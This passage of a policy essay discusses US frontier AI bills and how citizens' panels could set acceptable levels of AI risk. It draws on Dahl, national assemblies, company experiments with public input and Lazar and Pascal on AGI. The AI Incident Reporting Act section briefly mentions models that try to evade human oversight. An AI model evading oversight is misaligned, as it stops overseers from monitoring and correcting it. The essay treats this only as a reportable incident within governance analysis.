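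The inspectors' independence is less certain. Each developer would choose its own inspector, and an inspector would have an interest in being chosen again. The bill addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules, licences that the department must revoke for serious failure, and a yearly report on the market from Congress's auditors. But it makes inspectors immune from most lawsuits over a disaster, which removes one reason to be strict. The official who licenses them would be a political appointee of the commerce secretary, and the bill doesn't require the Senate to consent to the appointment.

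The bill also sets limits on emergency orders:

| Step | Rule in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Provisional order stopping or restricting a model | Lapses after 45 days at most |
| Final order | Lapses after 90 days, but the secretary can renew it with a new finding |
| Notice to Congress | Within three days, to four committees, with a classified annex if necessary |
| Publication | Final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions |
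| Court review | After a final order, except for constitutional claims |

This would have improved on the open-ended letter that Anthropic received in June. Congress would have had a copy and a statement of reasons by the following Monday. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing at which the government had to produce its evidence, though the secretary could have chosen the official who presided. But the June controls lasted only 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole period, and the courts would have had almost no role. The secretary would also renew his own final orders, a weakness shared with the National Emergencies Act.

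Another clause would make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use an export-control letter for that purpose, though it might still try to by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a separate Republican bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to report within seven days that a model had, for example, tried to evade human oversight or shown that it could greatly speed up AI research. If there were an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the Commerce Department would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours. According to Capitol Releases, the bill's supporters argue that the United States has had no clear and formal way to find out when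 something goes wrong.

The bill repeats some of the mistakes of intelligence oversight. If one party controlled both chambers, it would hold eight of the ten places, whereas the group of eight that is briefed on covert action is split evenly between the parties. The bill gives the ten members no right to share the reports with expert staff. It also exempts the reports from public disclosure and sets no date for telling the public about them. Some confidentiality is sensible, because companies report more candidly when a report can't be used against them, and the bill mostly forbids such use. But the government could still publish yearly totals, as California will.

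None of these three bills would make officials publish the framework they wrote under Executive Order 14409 or their criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) focuses on that gap. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

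The centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds much of their work, so they would be better at catching the NSA's technical mistakes than at resisting its wishes. De Mooy suggests that officials who fail to report on the review system should have to notify an inspector general or Congress. If they kept failing to report, the system would expire unless Congress renewed it.

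Congress has been slow to act on AI. By mid-September 2026, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month, some House Democrats asked the speaker to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Any of the 11 bills that haven't passed by January will lapse, and Democrats will then control the House.

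Whoever rewrites the FRONTIER Act should re-examine two of its definitions. The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials can raise that threshold but not lower it, even though better methods keep reducing the computing needed to build a dangerous model. The Act also defines adequate safety as the point where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and it asks licensed inspectors to judge whether a developer has reached that point. These inspectors are private firms hired by the developer. They can estimate how likely a disaster is, but this definition would also have them decide how many deaths the benefits are worth.

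## Citizens' panels and public choice of acceptable risk

Robert Dahl proposed a "minipopulus", a panel of about a thousand citizens chosen by lot who would study one issue for a year with expert help. He intended it for questions of the kind AI raises, such as how many deaths an AI model's benefits are worth.

Dahl (1987) wanted to narrow the gap in knowledge between voters and the people who make policy for them. In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia*, an article that draws on his book about nuclear weapons, he argues that wiser leaders would not be enough, because they would not improve ordinary citizens' judgement. Citizens need to know enough to judge an issue themselves, or at least to know when they can safely leave it to someone else. The conclusions of a citizens' panel would show what the public would prefer if everyone had studied the issue as closely as the panel had.

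In *After the Revolution?* (1970), Dahl proposed councils of several hundred people to advise the president, members of Congress, governors and big-city mayors. Members would serve for a year and meet for several weeks in total. By 1987 he wanted panels of a thousand people, meeting by telecommunications, with one panel choosing the issues for the others. He kept that size in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). *From Dahl to O'Leary* (Snider, 2007) quotes a passage in which Dahl calls the panel a complement to legislatures, not a substitute. It would rank the options but make no laws, and officials who disagreed with it would have to explain why.

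The panel would depend on its advisers. Dahl wanted independent professional associations to appoint them, and admitted he was worried about bringing back Plato's guardians "in the guise of democracy". The danger is greater with AI, because many of the people who know the strongest models best work for the companies that build them.

### The record of citizens' panels

Governments and other organisations have run more than 1,000 panels of randomly selected citizens, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* Most were far smaller than Dahl wanted. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) found that the panels in a database kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had a median of 40 members. Only six of the panels had more than 800.

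South Korea offers the closest precedent for a decision about a dangerous technology. President Moon Jae-in had promised in his 2017 campaign to cancel two partly built nuclear reactors, but his government let a panel decide, drawing its members from a survey of about 20,000 people. The 471 who finished spent about a month studying arguments from both sides and met for a final three-day session. As undecided members made up their minds, support for completing the reactors rose from 36.6% to 59.5%, and support for cancelling them from 27.6% to 40.5%. Moon accepted the result, and construction resumed. A small majority of the panel also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, so members could evidently treat the two reactors and long-term energy policy as separate questions. But they had to choose between two options, which is easier than setting a level of acceptable risk.

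Ireland asked a panel of 99 citizens to consider its abortion law. In 2017, 64% of the panel members who voted recommended making abortion lawful regardless of the reason, and the next year 66% of voters in a referendum chose to remove the constitutional ban. A later Irish assembly on gender equality led to two proposed amendments, on family and care, which voters rejected in March 2024 with 68% and 74% against. The government had written its own wording for the amendments, so those votes are an imperfect test of the assembly's judgement.

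A government can also ignore much of what a panel says. In France, 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change, and President Macron had promised to pass their work on "without filter". He immediately rejected three, and his government later weakened or dropped many others. The members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken up their proposals.

Small panels can also misrepresent the public by chance. Spada and Peixoto imagine a policy that 60% of the population supports. In 95% of random samples of 40 people, support would be between 45% and 75%. About one sample in eight would have no majority for the policy. That would almost never happen in a sample of a thousand, so Dahl had a good reason to choose a large panel.

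Even a large panel is less reliable than a survey of the same size, because its members influence one another, so another panel that heard the same evidence might reach a different conclusion. Spada and Peixoto suggest combining several independent panels, though they warn that this is costly and technically difficult. The cost might be worthwhile for an AI risk limit, because a legislature could be more confident in a number that several panels had reached separately.

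### Public input at AI companies

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams had applied. The winners built and tested prototypes, including video discussions and tools for finding agreement between opposing groups. They learned that people's views could change often and that people without good internet access were hard to reach. OpenAI did not commit to following any result.

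Anthropic went further that year and trained a model on rules the public had helped write. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting "constitution" overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on it did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and showed less social bias. This was a research model, but Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released, according to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025).

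These experiments showed that public input can change how a model behaves without making it less capable. They are weak evidence about public decisions on dangerous abilities, because participants were choosing a chatbot's manners and values, not whether the company should build the next model.

### Panels on AI since 2024

More recent panels have discussed how governments should regulate and use AI. A jury of 24 people in Ireland studied AI in health care between September and December 2024 and asked for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In December 2025, an Irish parliamentary committee called for a national citizens' assembly on AI, RTÉ reported. The committee repeated the call in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

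In October 2025, Stanford researchers brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to consider Colorado's AI law, which covered algorithms that make decisions about people. The state has since weakened the law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that the researchers compared the participants with control groups. This comparison helps separate the effect of deliberation from other changes in opinion.

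The best-documented recruitment is from French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 (about 2.5%) volunteered for four days of meetings over two weekends in November 2025. People who placed themselves on the right made up 11.2% of the survey's respondents but only 6.8% of the volunteers. Weighted selection raised their share to 8.1% among the final 40 members. Such weighting can correct for politics or education, but not for whatever makes some people willing to take part.

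The Swiss members wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and long-term funding for research. A university research centre organised the panel, which raises doubt about whether it influenced the funding proposal. The members may well have wanted research funding anyway, but a more neutral host would have avoided that doubt.

In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State held an assembly on its use of AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 29 members, each paid $500, met over three weekends. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the number of members as 40. The assembly passed 35 recommendations, each with at least 80% support, including one that humans always make final decisions. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees without replacing whole departments got 79% and failed, by one vote if all 29 members voted.

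Members in Snohomish disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others preferred a limit of about 5%. For a system handling 1,000 cases, the lower limit would require the county to act after more than about 50 errors instead of 150. Members didn't need to understand neural networks to judge this, but they did need to know how an error would affect the person involved, because a wrong answer about library hours matters much less than one during an emergency call.

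Council members said they would consider turning the recommendations into law. However, some participants were dismayed to learn how many AI tools the county already used, and one asked why the assembly was meeting at all.

### How much power the panels had

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels scale rates such exercises from L0, where a company or government decides alone, to L5, where it has handed over a whole area of decisions. They place Anthropic's experiment and Meta's similar public forums at L1. The other placements below are rough.

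| Level | What the democratic process can do | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Anthropic's decision about who could use Mythos Preview |
| L1 | Give advice, which the authority may use as it likes | Anthropic's constitution experiment, Snohomish County |
| L2 | Write a complete decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance | South Korea's reactor panel, though no law bound the president |
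| L3 | Make a binding decision when the authority asks for one | Ireland's 2018 referendum |
| L4 | Make binding decisions that start automatically when a condition is met | Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts, though its members do not represent the public |
| L5 | Also decide when and how such processes take place | None of these cases |

OpenAI's grants paid for methods that might later be used at L1. The Swiss assembly barely reaches L1, because no government had asked for its advice. Dahl's minipopulus would be a strong form of L1, since officials would have to give reasons for ignoring it. Anthropic could have reached L2 and kept its veto by stating beforehand which public rules it would accept and on what grounds it would refuse the rest.

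Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organisation could make worse decisions if it is bound by a citizens' panel that is poorly informed or unrepresentative. They therefore assess how well a panel informs its members and resists manipulation, as well as how much power it has.

### Dividing the decision

Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a democratic process may be suitable for setting the safety thresholds a model must meet before release. An unsafe release can harm people who had no part in it and can't opt out, and the harm may be serious enough to justify the cost of consulting them. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, proposes that the public define values and priorities and that experts put them into practice. This separates the value judgements in a safety decision from the technical ones, but a law would have to be more specific.

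Under a workable law, a citizens' panel could first hear evidence and recommend how much risk is acceptable, who may be exposed to it, and who must prove that a model is safe. The legislature would vote on those recommendations, so that elected representatives were responsible for them. Independent assessors would then judge whether each model met the standard. A public body answerable to the legislature could still refuse a model that passed, but only the legislature, in an open vote, could allow one that failed.

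Britain has done something similar for nuclear power. After a public inquiry into a new reactor, Sizewell B, the inspector recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that the public and Parliament could debate them. The regulator's published guidance said that no member of the public should face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year from a large industrial plant, a limit that officials chose but anyone could object to.

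A limit of 1 in 10,000 on each person's annual risk of death would be far too high for AI. Few people live beside a power station, but a technology that exposed all 8 billion people to that risk would kill 800,000 a year on average. An AI law would therefore also need to limit the total harm, and perhaps set a stricter limit on harm to people who get few of the benefits.

Even a good limit on risk may not determine whether a model is allowed if the risk estimates are uncertain. Suppose the law allows a model only if its annual chance of causing a major disaster is below 1 in 10,000. One assessor puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, so the model fails. Their geometric mean, which forecasters sometimes use when estimates differ by large factors, is about 1 in 32,000, so it passes. Whoever chooses the averaging method would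 decide whether the company can release the model, and the public might never notice. The law should therefore specify how to combine the estimates.

Testing can give a firm number for only some kinds of failure. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 independent attempts without a failure. Testers can do that when checking whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but nobody can run thousands of trials of a worldwide disaster. Assessors would have to infer that risk from smaller tests, and safety researchers disagree widely about such judgements.

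In the worst cases, the important public choice is what should happen when nobody knows the risk. A citizens' panel can make this choice without probability estimates by deciding who has to prove what. If developers must prove that a model is safe, they can't release it while estimates of its risk are uncertain, which could deprive patients of a useful medical model. They can release it if the government must instead prove that it is dangerous, but that could expose everyone to an unknown danger.

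A panel can set a limit without classified evidence, but it needs that evidence to check whether a model meets the limit. Rose would leave matters beyond public view, such as national security, to experts. But that would remove public oversight where mistakes are hardest for outsiders to notice.

A smaller group drawn from the panel could see the evidence in confidence. American federal grand juries work this way, with 16 to 23 citizens, sworn to secrecy, deciding whether prosecutors have enough evidence to bring a case. In 2010 they declined to indict in only 11 of about 162,000 cases. Prosecutors drop many weak cases beforehand, but the jurors also usually hear only the prosecutor's side. A group reviewing an AI model would need its own technical staff and someone whose job was to argue against release. To pass the four tests of delegation, it would also have to be able to send the assessors'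 decision back and eventually publish its reasons.

### Whether voters would be too lax

This division of labour would be dangerous if voters were more willing than experts to take risks with AI, but recent polls suggest they are less willing. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a report on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago published in October 2026, found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was too slow. In the Swiss survey, 70% wanted public authorities to control AI's development strictly, and 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The forecasting panel's experts were also more optimistic than the American public about AI's overall effect.

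The comparison between experts and the public depends on which experts are asked, since some employees at the leading companies want training to stop. But it doesn't support the idea that experts as a group must protect the public from its own recklessness.

Polls can't supply the risk limit, however. A person who says AI is moving too fast has not said what she would give up to slow it down, or whether she would still want to if China did not slow down too. She may be thinking of her job rather than a catastrophe. Swiss respondents could choose up to two priorities for AI policy, and 36.4% of their answers were for privacy, compared with 21.3% for preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. Voters might generally be more cautious than experts but pay less attention to the rare disasters that worry some experts most.

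People also hold conflicting views until they have to choose. In the same survey, 69% called AI a serious threat to privacy and data security, and 63% said it made life simpler. A panel can ask its members to weigh these trade-offs, and their caution may change as they do. One Snohomish member arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI and came to accept it for services such as translation. A software engineer who arrived optimistic gave more weight to AI's social effects by the end. These two cases can't show whether a larger panel would become more or less cautious.

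### Mandate, framing and cover

Voters do not elect a citizens' panel, and Dahl himself gave this as a reason not to let one make laws. Equality by Lot's *Dahl's arguments against an allotted legislature* (2010) quotes him asking to whom a legislature chosen by lot would answer. He also feared that a sample of 500 could differ considerably from the population. This fear is exaggerated for a truly random sample, since one of that size would miss a 60% majority only a few times in a million. The worry about accountability is more serious. Snider quotes the journalist Jonathan Rauch's warning that a citizens' assembly "won't be insulated from politics but will be insulated from political accountability", because lobbyists could still try to influence its members.

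Under the division of labour, the legislature adopts the limit, which answers this objection. But legislators may then ignore the panel, and panel members who expect to be ignored have little reason to study hard. Requiring the legislature to vote on the panel's recommendation within, say, six months would give panel members a reason to take the work seriously and let voters see which legislators rejected the panel's advice.

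Organisers can also steer a panel by choosing the question and the speakers. In Snohomish, a member complained that facilitators dismissed concerns about the environmental effects of data centres. She and others wrote their own recommendations, which the organisers eventually agreed to include as an appendix. The panel was writing rules for county employees but never heard from them. Dahl's separate panel for choosing the agenda would help, as would a right for members to add questions and call witnesses.

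A panel's voting rule also affects how much power a minority has. With an 80% threshold, six of the Snohomish panel's 29 members could block any recommendation. If a panel on frontier AI needed 80% to permit a risk, a minority could protect everyone from it, but if 80% were needed to forbid it, the same minority could impose the risk on everyone else.

Companies may use consultation as cover for decisions they have already made. Rose, who works at IBM and used to work on public engagement at Meta, argues that consultation can "ease anxiety, and boost adoption" of AI. Both are useful to a company whether or not its product is safe. He cites a rise in Taiwanese citizens' trust in government from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, after Taiwan introduced digital consultation. But Taiwan also changed its government in 2016 and handled the start of the Covid-19 pandemic well, so consultation may explain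 only part of the rise. The best protection is a commitment made before the company sees the result. A company that promises only to listen is at L1, however many people it consults.

A fair process could still let a majority impose its values. Ovadya and colleagues reply that individuals should make most choices about AI for themselves, and that collective decisions are for effects people can't avoid. A panel therefore has a good claim to decide how much pandemic risk everyone must accept, but a weak one to decide which political opinions a chatbot may discuss with an adult. A majority could still approve a risk that falls mainly on a minority or on foreigners. A court-enforceable limit on the risk to any one group would reduce that danger.

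### Whether to build it at all

A panel that sets a limit for releasing models has already accepted that someone will build them. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) ask whether democracies should allow companies to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. They think it is plainly undemocratic for a few companies to make that choice for everyone, even with guardrails, and that the public should first have to approve the goal.

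Lazar and Pascal give experiments like OpenAI's and Anthropic's some credit, but write that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because whoever accepts inputs also decides where to invite them. This arrangement fails Dahl's test that the public must control the agenda. If the public did approve, Lazar and Pascal would want a well-funded public programme alongside the private ones, since investors would otherwise use their billions to set the agenda.

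Their deeper worry is an AI that works exactly as intended. If it governed better than people do, governments would be tempted to let it carry out rules, then write them, and finally choose society's priorities, all without anyone having to seize power. They think people would also stop using whatever controls they had kept, because people have a poor record of supervising automated systems. A safety limit would not prevent this, because a perfectly safe system would be the most tempting to obey.

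Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as proof that societies can decline a technology. But cloning was easier to give up than AGI would be, because it promised little profit and no military advantage, and a country that gave it up had little to fear from one that did not. If Americans voted against AGI, their decision would not bind China, but they could instruct their government to seek a joint halt. If they voted in favour, they could set the terms on which companies may continue. Either vote would have to come before a company trains such a system.
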